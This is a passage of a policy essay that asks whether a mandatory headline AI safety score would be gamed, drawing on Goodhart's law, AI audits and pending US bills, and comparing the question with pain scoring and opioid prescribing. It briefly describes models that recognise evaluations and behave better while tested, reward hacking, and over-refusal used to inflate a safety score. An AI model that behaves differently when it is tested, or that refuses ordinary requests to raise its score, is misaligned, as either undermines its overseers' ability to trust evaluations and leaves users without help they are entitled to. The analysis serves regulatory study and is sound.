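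### Four ways a proxy fails

The objection that developers will game a required score covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, some of which would arise even if no developer tried to game the score.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Every score is the true quality plus some error, so picking the best score also selects for lucky errors. If ten versions of a chatbot each have a true violation rate of 6.2%, and each is tested on a separate random sample of 12,000 prompts, the best will score about 5.9% on average. With a reference rate of 4%, that is enough to change an AILuminate grade from Fair to Good. A larger test shrinks the effect, but any inexact measure will have some of it.

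In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks its goal over the ordinary range but stops doing so at extreme values. Lowering a model's violation rate from 20% to 5% probably requires it to get better at recognizing dangerous requests. Close to zero, most of the remaining violations may come from ambiguous requests, and the surest way to eliminate them is to refuse everything that looks similar. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where the relationship will fail. That paper is about how far to push the training of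 general-purpose AI, but a regulator choosing a pass mark would face the same difficulty.

Causal Goodhart occurs when two things are correlated without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a program that learns to predict people's ratings may come to reward length. A model trained on those predictions writes longer answers that are no better. A safety test could similarly reward disclaimers, which often accompany careful medical advice but are easy to add to careless advice.

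The adversarial variant requires a scored party with goals of its own. Gasser and his coauthors cite Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test ended. A developer could build a model that does something similar. Gasser and his coauthors think a model might also learn to do this in training, without anyone intending it. People who design tests therefore worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

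Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects" under this heading. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A required score that carries rewards or penalties fits this pattern because the regulator deliberately changes what the developer wants. Noise, by contrast, would distort even a voluntary score that nobody had an incentive to improve.

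### What a finite test can and can't prevent

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that adding more tests can never fully make up for what tests leave out. They use "reward hacking" to mean perverse optimization by the model itself. Their agent is an AI model in training and their principal is the company that designs it, so applying their results to a company and its regulator requires a further inference.

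In Wang and Huang's model, an output has many dimensions of quality, and the test covers only some of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them. It weights each tested dimension by a mix of the test's reward and the designer's true priorities, and each untested dimension by only a reduced share of its true priority. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then never puts more than the ideal effort into an untested dimension, and generally puts in less. They also prove that overall quality falls short of the ideal. A tested dimension can also get less effort than the ideal if the test gives it too little weight. The 90–10 split above is the simplest case of their result, with two dimensions, only one of which is tested.

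The proof compares an incomplete test with perfection, so it doesn't show whether an incomplete test is worse than none. It also assumes that an agent with no test to pass would follow the designer's true priorities exactly. For a company, this would mean that an unregulated developer already divides its effort as the public would wish, and people who want a required score generally want one because they doubt that.

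Another proof concerns models that use tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Each tool adds at least one thing to test, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of all pairs interact, ten tools require at least 19 tests and a hundred tools at least 1,090. A tester who runs two tests per tool can therefore cover everything with ten tools, but at most 18% with a hundred. Unless the number of tests run grows with the square of the number of tools, the share covered shrinks toward zero.

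Shrinking a test's coverage makes the score less informative, but it need not make distortion grow without limit, as Wang and Huang conclude it must. Under their own equations, a test that covered nothing would cause no distortion, because it would not pull the agent away from the designer's priorities. With 100 equally important hazards and fixed total effort, tripling the private value of one hazard leaves safety about 2% below the ideal, while tripling the value of half of them leaves it 11% below. A narrow test becomes seriously distorting when the stakes attached to it are very large.

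They also argue against relying on one clever overall grade to cover everything, because a single number gives the agent only one direction in which to improve, however elaborate the grading behind it. This also applies to a headline safety score, except that a developer would usually know its results on the separate parts. It would have the information it needed to improve them evenly but would lack a reason to do so.

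Wang and Huang present the rest of their argument as conjecture. Up to this point, the agent optimizes for a fixed test, but they suspect that a sufficiently capable agent would start to degrade the test itself by producing outputs that are harder to assess. They call the first situation the Goodhart regime and the second the Campbell regime, though the second is narrower than Campbell's own law. They conjecture that a threshold of capability separates the two, and that just above it there may be a "capability trap", where a more capable agent leaves the designer worse off. Neither conjecture has a complete proof, and both assume that a test covers less as the agent improves.

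The distinction matters for regulation even if the threshold does not exist. If developers optimize for a test they cannot change, a regulator gets safer models by improving it. But if they can weaken the test, they may undo the regulator's improvements faster than it can make them. Companies can do this without highly capable models, as the last route below shows.

### Routes open to a developer

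Theory identifies several ways to raise a score without making a model safer, although it can't tell us how often developers take them.

Refusing more requests is probably the easiest way for developers to raise a safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, criticizes treating refusal rates as real-world outcomes and points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Fear of losing customers does least to discourage extra refusals on subjects that few paying customers ask about.

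A developer can also train toward the test without seeing the actual questions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, describe models that say "I may be wrong" but are bad at judging when they are wrong, and models that refuse a harmful request but comply when it is slightly reworded. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the problem as a corrupt election in which data sets are voters, models are candidates, and training on a data set buys its vote. In the worst case, no efficient method finds the smallest set of votes a developer must buy to come first. But the paper calculates the exact number needed for any particular collection of data sets, and a required score would use a particular collection.

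A developer could also raise its score by choosing which version of a model to submit. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied Arena, a website that ranks models by having users choose between pairs of anonymous answers. The differences between models are small, with the top model beating the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. The researchers prove that a producer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first can gain by entering copies of it, because each copy has another chance to rank first by luck. They assume that the producer releases every copy. A developer could exploit the same luck less visibly by testing many versions privately and submitting only the winner. It could also obtain its score with a filter switched on, then sell the model without one.

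Developers can neglect untested hazards without deceiving anyone, and the score would not reveal it. A common score might also lead all developers to neglect the same hazards. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, offer some evidence that companies with different strengths can keep them while competing on a shared ranking. Their model allows this, and in data from Arena and OpenRouter they found that developers improved most where they lagged but kept advantages in particular categories. However, the ranking covered all those categories. A company gains nothing on a shared ranking from being good at something the ranking leaves out, so the finding gives little reason to expect developers to differ on untested hazards.

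Finally, a developer can lobby over definitions. A law would have to define what counts as a deployed model, a hazard and a violation, and a small change of wording could improve a developer's score more than a year of safety research. *The governance misspecification problem* describes how a definition can defeat a law. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording devices, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act didn't cover a device that copied music from a hard drive, and admitted that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Congress had weakened the Act by mistake, by focusing on the wrong technology, but a developer with good lobbyists could ask for such an exclusion while legislators were still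 drafting the law.

### Why critics see the same structure in pain scoring

People who blame pain scoring for excessive opioid prescriptions argue that doctors were measured on the patient's pain rating or survey answer, but not on other tasks, such as finding the cause of the pain, helping the patient move again and avoiding addiction. A doctor had only a few minutes for all of this. Writing a prescription took one minute and might lower the pain rating within the hour, while the alternatives took longer and often had less visible results.

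The timing of HCAHPS strengthens this argument, because six weeks is long enough for patients to report relief but too short for most of what might go wrong later. The pain questions didn't record whether a patient was still taking oxycodone a year afterward. On this view, overprescribing is the medical counterpart of over-refusal, since both are quick, entirely within the control of the doctor or developer being scored, and harmful to someone else. Haupt and colleagues list payment for performance in health care as a known case of effort shifting toward whatever is measured, though they don't discuss pain.

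How well pain scoring fits this argument depends on what doctors did once they had to ask patients to rate their pain. If a rating of 8 led them to write a prescription, the two tasks competed for their time, and the multitask model predicts harm. If it led them to examine the patient more carefully, the tasks were complements, and the model predicts better care.

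## The cases for one public score and for several separate measures

The multitask model is a warning about what a government rewards. Most people who accept it still want someone to test AI models, but they disagree about what to do with the results. Some would combine them into one number that anyone can read. Others would keep them separate, or rely less on test results and more on inspecting the developer.

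### A number for people who won't read the report

The best arguments for a required headline score come mostly from people who were defending something slightly different, such as a voluntary grade, a stricter transparency law or the scoring of pain, so the case for it has to be pieced together.

One public score would help readers who aren't experts. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards that can run to well over a hundred pages. A school district's purchasing officer choosing between three chatbots would have to read three system cards, which describe different tests run under different conditions, and might still not know which chatbot was safest for a 14-year-old. A legislator has the same problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more won't solve it, because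 companies have good reason to keep many important details confidential and it takes an expert to interpret them. They conclude that experts should audit the companies, but the same premise also supports a headline score. MLCommons designed its single grade for non-expert readers like these.

A long list of results also lets each company advertise the one it likes best. Suppose five companies are equally good, and luck alone decides which comes first on each of 12 hazards. Each company has a 93% chance of coming first on at least one hazard, since the chance of missing out on all 12 is (4/5)^12, or about 7%. About two times in three, all five companies can truthfully say they lead the industry on at least one hazard. If the law required a single score for comparing them, only one company could say it had the best score.

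Without an outside score, the public judges an AI company largely by what the company writes about itself. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer writes its own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks this is too weak. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to tobacco companies, which distorted the public's understanding despite the available evidence.

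Adding an auditor doesn't fully solve this if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require such an audit every year. Under its July 2026 text, the auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. A cautious company that broke one of its strict promises could therefore get a worse report than a careless company that kept its lax ones. The bill would limit this problem by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks and, for the very largest developers, having a second inspector judge whether the framework is adequate. A headline score would avoid the problem altogether, because every company would face the same test.

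A public score also puts pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to strengthen companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly, and newspapers can report a D+ more easily than a long assessment of the same company. It is less clear how much companies change in response, and Anthropic's overall grade hardly changed in a year.

### What defenders of scoring take from the pain episode

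People who favor scoring argue that hospitals ignored undertreated pain until somebody recorded it. When Charles Cleeland and colleagues surveyed American outpatients whose cancer had spread in the early 1990s, they judged that 42% of those in pain were getting inadequate painkillers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *7 things to know about the history of The Joint Commission*, the pain specialist Mitchell Max had already called in 1990 for clinicians to have bedside tools to guide their use of painkillers, for patients to report their symptoms in a way that drove treatment, and for hospitals to ask patients how satisfied they were.

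David Baker of the Joint Commission defended this effort in JAMA in 2017. According to Becker's Hospital Review, he concluded that concerns about unintended consequences "should not serve as a deterrent" to such goals. He accepted that applying the standards, which the Joint Commission itself had written, had contributed to the later rise in opioid treatment. But he argued that an organization should learn from the side effects of a worthwhile measure and keep pursuing its goal.

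By 2004 the Joint Commission had removed the phrase "fifth vital sign" from its accreditation manual. In January 2017 it proposed that hospitals monitor opioid prescriptions, assess how pain limits patients' physical function and promote treatments other than drugs. Prescription monitoring is a paired measure, because a hospital that lowers its pain ratings by prescribing more opioids gets a worse prescription figure.

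But that proposal came 16 years after the first scored inspections. An AI regulator that moved as slowly would be correcting a score it had designed for models that people stopped using more than a decade earlier. Baker's argument is much stronger if the regulator checks for side effects from the start.

The pain precedent also doesn't justify a single headline score. The patient Baker remembered from the 1990s needed someone to ask about the pain and write down the answer. A hospital-wide average would not have helped, and could have hidden that patient among hundreds who were comfortable. Neglected pain became visible because staff kept a separate record for each person. For AI, this is a reason to test every hazard and publish each result, but not to add the results together. Defenders of a single number are left with the argument that some readers won't look at 12 results, and they have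 to accept that those readers will miss whatever the total conceals.

### What an average conceals

Take two invented models that testers have tried on five hazards. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts that the model handled safely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | 91 |
| Medical advice | 99 | 90 |
| Harassment | 99 | 92 |
| Cyberattacks | 98 | 90 |
| Biological weapons | 65 | 92 |
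| Average | 92 | 91 |
| Lowest result | 65 | 90 |
| At least 90 on every hazard? | No | Yes |

Model A responds unsafely to more than a third of the prompts about biological weapons, but it has a higher average than Model B because it scores seven to nine points higher on every other hazard. If models had to score at least 90 on every hazard, Model A would fail and Model B would pass.

A regulator could keep the average but give biological weapons more weight. Raising their weight from an equal share of 20% to 23%, and dividing the rest equally among the other hazards, is enough to put B ahead. No experiment can show which weight is correct, because the answer depends on how many leaked medical records someone considers as bad as a little help with a weapon. The regulator would have to make that judgment, and both developers would have good reason to lobby over the weight.

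A regulator could instead publish each model's lowest result, rather than an average, as its single score. That would be 65 for A and 90 for B. A strong result on one hazard could no longer make up for a weak result on another, so A's developer would have a strong reason to work on the hazard it had neglected. However, the lowest result depends on how hard the testers make each set of prompts. If they write very hard prompts about biology and easy ones about privacy, nearly every model will get its lowest result in biology, whatever the real danger.

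*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an assessor rate each planned use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, harm to third parties, human control and auditability. The system could operate only if all five ratings reached thresholds set for that country and field. The risk and harm ratings would have to be reversed so that more risk or harm gives a lower number, but the formula doesn't include this step. Saparning would allow a weighted average only for low-risk uses.

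For dangerous uses, the lower end of each rating's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold. This would make passing depend much less on luck, and a developer with a safe model would want a bigger test. Suppose the threshold is 95% and a model handles 96% of the prompts safely. With 300 prompts, the lower end of the usual 95% margin of error is about 94%, so the model fails. With 3,000 prompts, the lower end rises to about 95.3%, so the model passes.

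However, a safe model can easily fail a test that requires a pass on every hazard. If a model is safe enough on all 12 hazards in a test but has a 5% chance of failing each part through bad luck, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. The regulator can allow retakes, but then an unsafe model can also retake a part until it passes by luck.

Both methods fail on very rare disasters. Suppose Model C breaks the safety standard on 5% of prompts, always in minor ways. Model D does so on only 1%, but on one further prompt in 100,000 it gives help that leads to a catastrophe a million times worse than a minor violation. D's violation rate is 1.001%, so it looks five times safer than C. But D's expected harm per prompt is equivalent to about 10 minor violations, compared with 0.05 for C, so D is about 200 times worse.

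Separate measures wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A random test of 12,000 prompts has an 11% chance of producing at least one of D's catastrophic responses. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 prompts without a catastrophic response. They could use fewer by concentrating on the prompts most likely to cause one, but they would have to guess correctly which those are. This is a good reason to look at how a company builds and guards its models as well as at how the models answer questions.

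### Audits and their levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, calls for independent experts to verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. Auditors might examine a model's internals, how it was trained, how the company divides its computing power, and records of the company's decisions. They would also interview staff. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

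The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. A developer can also change a model or the software around it at any time, so a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, which a grade printed on a product's packaging cannot do.

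Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organization. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. AAL-1 is current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

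The weakness of this scheme is that its levels, which run from 1 to 4, look like safety scores but indicate only how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, and a purchasing officer writing a tender will be tempted to ask for "AAL-2 or above". A company could meet that requirement with an AAL-2 audit that found serious problems, while a competitor with a clean AAL-1 audit lost the contract.

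A developer trying to raise its level would at least have to open more of its business to auditors, which is a better thing to compete over than refusals. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who awards AAL-2 generously will attract clients. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to audit the auditors. These safeguards would make the level more reliable, but a buyer could still misread it.

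Audits also would not entirely solve the problem of the school district's purchasing officer. Companies would publish shortened or redacted reports and keep the full versions for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. The public would get more trustworthy reports than it gets now, but they would still be prose rather than numbers.

### Safety cases and resident evaluators

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't give anyone significant help in making a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and cite tests in which experts tried to extract it. Alternatively, the developer could concede that the model has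 the knowledge but argue that filters would block the answers, and cite the results of attempts to get past them.

A reviewer would challenge these arguments in different ways. The first fails if the model withheld information it could have given, and the second fails if someone finds a new jailbreak. Averaging the results would be a mistake, because strong evidence about privacy can't make up for a flaw in the argument about weapons.

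However, the developer writes the safety case and can choose a flattering argument, so the safety case's value depends on how well someone looks for flaws in it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

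That person might work inside the company. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California calls "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he has heard. A resident evaluator could see models that the company uses internally but never sells, and could watch what happens between formal tests. This would make it harder for a developer to prepare a better-behaved version just for those tests.

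Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may, however, come to see things their way. Their independence also depends on who employs them, and their usefulness depends on how many there are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal that relied on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch, and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading developers to assess. But the same proposal would have let a developer release its model if CAISI, the government's AI testing center, missed a deadline, so models could be released just because the agency was understaffed and slow.

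### What laws and bills require

Neither California nor the European Union requires a headline safety score. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, report on new models and give notice of serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies define levels of danger for each risk, decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. This resembles the rule that a model must pass on every hazard, except that the company proposes its own thresholds.

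The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The director of national intelligence leads the task force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Congress has three main proposals before it, none of them law. Hashim and colleagues compare who would do the checking and what the government could do with the findings, and none of the powers they describe depends on a score:

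- The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, also relies on independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, to test models against government standards before the company released them or used them itself. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

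The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline in November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In it, Jacobs complains that "the companies write their own rules", which is also a main argument for a headline score, but she proposes inspections backed by civil penalties. Even organizations that publish ratings have not asked Congress for a mandatory rating. In September, the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, which scores household products, joined ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

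The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal for a law without a score. A verifier would report at least every six months on its methods, the limits on its access, the adequacy of the developer's safety work, any deficiencies and how to correct them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on an earlier draft, called this kind of verification "an independent crash test". But car crash tests give buyers a star rating, and the verifier's report would contain no equivalent.

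Each organization that applied for a license would propose its own benchmarks and metrics. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, since AI capabilities and good practice both change. But two developers with different verifiers might get reports that nobody could compare, in which case the purchasing officer would be no better off than with the system cards.

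The bill also has the problem of weights. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Weighing benefits against that risk is a bolder judgment than averaging five hazards. It would also be as hard to check as the Future of Life Institute's expert grades, because the verifier's weights would be unwritten.

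The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each lead to a decision on whether a company may release its model. That decision would in effect be a pass-or-fail score, with higher stakes than any grade from MLCommons or the Future of Life Institute. As with China's pass marks, developers would gain little by exceeding the standard for approval.

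## Did scoring pain increase opioid prescribing?

Under the multitask argument, pain scoring does harm only if the ratings changed what doctors and nurses did. Several teams compared care before and after the new rules, and their findings range from a dangerous side effect becoming twice as common to no visible change. Showing that the rules caused the national rise in opioid prescriptions takes more evidence, because prescriptions might have risen just as fast without the rules.

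### Hospitals where the rating chose the drug

The clearest harm occurred at a cancer hospital in Florida after it began basing pain treatment on patients' numeric ratings. Vila and colleagues (2005) found that patients' satisfaction with their pain care rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5 after the change. Reports of opioid oversedation, in which the drug makes a patient so drowsy that breathing may fail, rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 inpatient days. At those rates, a full 200-bed hospital would go from about 8 reports a year to about 18.

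Of the patients who became oversedated, 94% had a recorded drop in alertness beforehand. A dangerously drowsy patient can still report a high pain score, and treatment followed that score despite the recorded warning sign.

Vila and colleagues had no comparison hospital, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a hospital that starts a big pain program may also get better at reporting side effects. But reporting would have to improve a great deal to double the figure, and a rule based on the rating alone could plausibly lead to overdoses. Anyone who judged the program by patients' satisfaction would have considered it a success.

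Other hospitals tied ratings to drugs in different ways. In *Implementation of an ED Protocol for Pain Management at Triage* (2004), the nurses Patricia Campbell, Meriam Dennie and colleagues described a trauma center where nurses could give patients anything from acetaminophen to oxycodone on their own initiative, but a doctor had to examine anyone who rated their pain above 7. They reported faster pain relief and more satisfied patients. Requiring an examination at the highest ratings is safer than automatically giving a stronger drug.

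The University of South Alabama's *Pain Management Algorithm for Verbal Patients* (2019) is closer to the Florida rule. Patients who rate their pain from 4 to 6 get non-narcotic painkillers. A rating of 7 or above calls for acetaminophen plus 10 milligrams of oxycodone as needed, and if that fails, stronger treatment with morphine or fentanyl. One point on a scale that every patient uses differently can decide who gets an opioid, which gives patients who know the cutoff a reason to say 7.

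### A clinic where doctors ignored the rating

The veterans' rule of 1999 had much less effect at a general medicine clinic in one veterans' medical center. Researchers randomly picked 300 visits from before the rule and 300 from after it, covering all 15 of the clinic's primary care providers. They checked the records for seven signs that someone had evaluated or treated the patient's pain.

| What the record contained | Before the rule | After the rule |
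|---|---|---|
| Provider's own assessment of the pain | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| Physical examination for pain | 26.3% | 26.0% |
| Orders to investigate the pain | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| New painkiller | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| Change to an existing painkiller | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Other pain treatment | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Follow-up plan | 10.0% | 8.7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also looked at 79 patients who, after the rule took effect, rated their pain at 4 or more, which was high enough to call for a fuller assessment. For 22% of them, the record showed no attention to pain, and 52% got no new therapy at that visit.

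This is good evidence that a compulsory rating need not improve care, but weaker evidence that the rating didn't increase prescribing. With only 300 visits in each group, the true change in new painkiller prescribing could plausibly have been between a fall of about 2.5 percentage points and a rise of about 7, a relative increase of roughly 80%. The figures also include painkillers that are not opioids.

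Staff at some clinics recorded pain scores without asking patients for a number. Lorenz (2009) studied how accurately outpatient clinics recorded pain as the fifth vital sign. Staff had entered a numeric rating in 98% of cases, so a manager who checked only for missing ratings would have found nearly perfect compliance. But in about half of those cases, the patient said nobody had used the 0-to-10 scale. Presumably a nurse had asked something like "Any pain today?" and turned the answer into a number. Staff who did this were more likely to underestimate the pain.

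Pallimed's *Pain as the "5th Vital Sign" doesn't seem to help* (2006), a blog post on palliative care, called the clinic's results unsurprising and cited a much more ambitious, hospital-wide effort at Mount Sinai that had also failed to reduce the pain patients reported.

The Florida hospital and the veterans' clinic both recorded pain ratings from 0 to 10, but used them differently. In the clinic, the rating went onto a form for a doctor who also had to deal with the patient's blood pressure, diabetes and other complaints, and no rule required the doctor to treat the pain. In the hospital, a rule set the staff's next step according to the rating. Ratings change treatment most when a rule ties treatment to them, and such rules were written mostly in hospitals, not at the Joint Commission. Similarly, a regulator could simply file a required safety score, or a developer could train its models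 every week to improve it.

### Emergency departments and recovery rooms

Emergency departments fell between the two. In *Mandated pain scales improve frequency of ED analgesic administration* (2004), Nelson, Cohen and colleagues reviewed 521 visits before one emergency department began requiring a numeric pain rating and 479 afterward. The patients had kidney-stone pain, headaches or injuries, and the two groups were similar. The share who got a painkiller rose from 25% to 36%, and patients in worse pain were more likely to get one. That looks more like better care than a distorted response to scoring, although the figures don't separate opioids from other drugs.

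*The National Trend in Quality of Emergency Department Pain Management* (2007) does separate them. It used a national survey to compare 834 patients who arrived with a broken arm or leg in 1998–2000 with 1,230 who arrived in 2001–2003, after the Joint Commission's standards took effect. Staff assessed pain in 57% of the earlier patients and 74% of the later ones. The share who received an opiate rose from 50% to 56%, and the share who received any painkiller rose from 56% to 76%.

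These figures imply that the share given only non-opiate painkillers rose from 6% to 20%, so most of the extra patients treated got something milder than an opiate. But differences between the two groups may explain some of that contrast. After the researchers adjusted for patient, visit and hospital characteristics, the odds of getting any painkiller were 43% higher in the later period, well below the increase implied by the raw percentages. The odds of getting an opiate were 27% higher, almost exactly the increase implied by the raw percentages.

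A six-point rise in opiates for broken bones is little cause for concern, since a broken thigh bone hurts badly and doctors had been giving many such patients nothing for the pain. The comparison also can't show that the standards caused the rise, because they took effect everywhere at once, and doctors everywhere were also exposed to several years of drug advertising and medical education.

Asking about pain didn't always lead to treatment. In *Pain in the emergency department*, a study of several hospitals, staff recorded a pain assessment in 83% of cases, and patients' median pain rating on arrival was 8 out of 10. Only 60% of patients got a painkiller, typically after an hour and a half, and 74% went home in moderate to severe pain. Of those who got no painkiller, 42% wanted one, but fewer than a third of them had asked for it.

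Doctors prescribed an opioid at 20.8% of American emergency department visits in 2001 and at 31.0% in 2010. If the standards caused this rise, we might expect a jump soon after the date they took effect, rather than a climb over nine years. But habits and staff change slowly, so the gradual rise doesn't rule out the standards as a cause.

Frasco and colleagues (2005) compared surgical patients in recovery rooms, where they wake up after an operation, before and after the standards. Patients received more opiates afterward but did not stay longer in the recovery room. The increase could mean that hospitals were overmedicating patients, or that they had previously left them in pain. Telling these apart requires data on what happened to the patients.

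Also, the studies of wards and recovery rooms count doses given in the hospital, not the take-home prescriptions that people blame for the epidemic. A dose given on a ward is gone by the next day, but a patient who goes home with 60 tablets may take them for months or share them with a relative. Hospitals could have doubled the doses they gave on wards without changing what they prescribed for patients to take home, though a patient who leaves the hospital on opioids is probably more likely to keep taking them.

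### Baker's argument from the national trend

The Joint Commission's defense relies mainly on national figures. Baker pointed out that the number of opioid prescriptions filled by American retail pharmacies had been rising since the data series began in 1991, ten years before the standards took effect. He wrote that if growth sped up at all, it did so around 1997 or 1998, before the Joint Commission had released the standards. He thought the growth had probably begun because of concern about undertreated pain and because pain experts were reassuring doctors about opioids.

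*Dismantling the opioid crisis* (Baker, 2019), a letter to a medical journal, reports that pharmacies filled 76 million opioid prescriptions in 1991 and 97 million in 1997, an increase of 28%. It says that growth from 1997 to 2011 "appears to have been more rapid" and attributes this to the painkiller OxyContin and its marketing.

Opioid prescribing was already rising when the standards were introduced, so they did not start the rise. They could still have made it steeper, or kept it going when it would otherwise have leveled off. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many opioid prescriptions doctors would have written without the standards.

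The early figures don't clearly show whether the standards changed the trend in prescribing, because the answer depends on how the earlier trend is extended. From 1991 to 1997, prescriptions grew by an average of 3.5 million, or about 4%, a year. By 2011, they would have reached 146 million if they had kept growing by 3.5 million a year, or about 170 million if they had kept growing by 4% a year. Both projections are reasonable, though others are possible, and they differ by more than the whole increase from 1991 to 1997.

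The surgeon Pellegrini goes further than Baker in defending the Joint Commission. In a column for the American College of Surgeons (2019), he wrote that the rate of increase did not change after 2001, and that to claim otherwise "simply ignores these facts". He compared blaming the standards to suggesting that treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with antibiotics had produced resistant bacteria. This is an odd comparison for a defender to choose, because antibiotic use does encourage resistance. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics anyway because the patients would otherwise die.

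In a tally of prescriptions, five weak tablets also count the same as a three-month supply of strong ones. Researchers in southeast Michigan had better data from the pharmacy claims of 523,623 adult members of a health plan, none with a recorded cancer diagnosis, whom they followed from 1997 to 2011. They found that opioid prescriptions and the proportion of patients who used opioids long term rose steadily from January 2001, when the standards took effect. The average strength of the drugs also rose, except for one drop when a painkiller left the market, and so did the number of harmful events linked to opioids.

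The Michigan researchers fairly described this as "temporal evidence", since it consists of events happening in the expected order. The same standards applied to every member of the plan, so the study had no comparison group without them. Michigan was also a poor place to separate the effect of the standards from that of OxyContin's marketing, partly because the state had recently abolished a paperwork rule.

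### What the standards said and what hospitals read

Baker also called it a misconception that the Joint Commission wanted hospitals to treat pain until the rating reached zero, or to treat patients by an algorithm based on the rating. The introduction to the 2001 chapter on patient care asked for "individualized care". If Baker is right, the Florida hospital misread a sensible standard.

But much of the text Baker quoted was from the version in force when he was writing in 2016. Hospitals were told in that version to consider the risks of "dependency, addiction, and abuse", which is little evidence of what they read in 2001. In *The Joint Commission deserves some blame for the opioid crisis. Here's why*, Skeptical Scalpel (2016), a pseudonymous retired surgeon who once chaired a surgical department, therefore went back to the Joint Commission's early guidance.

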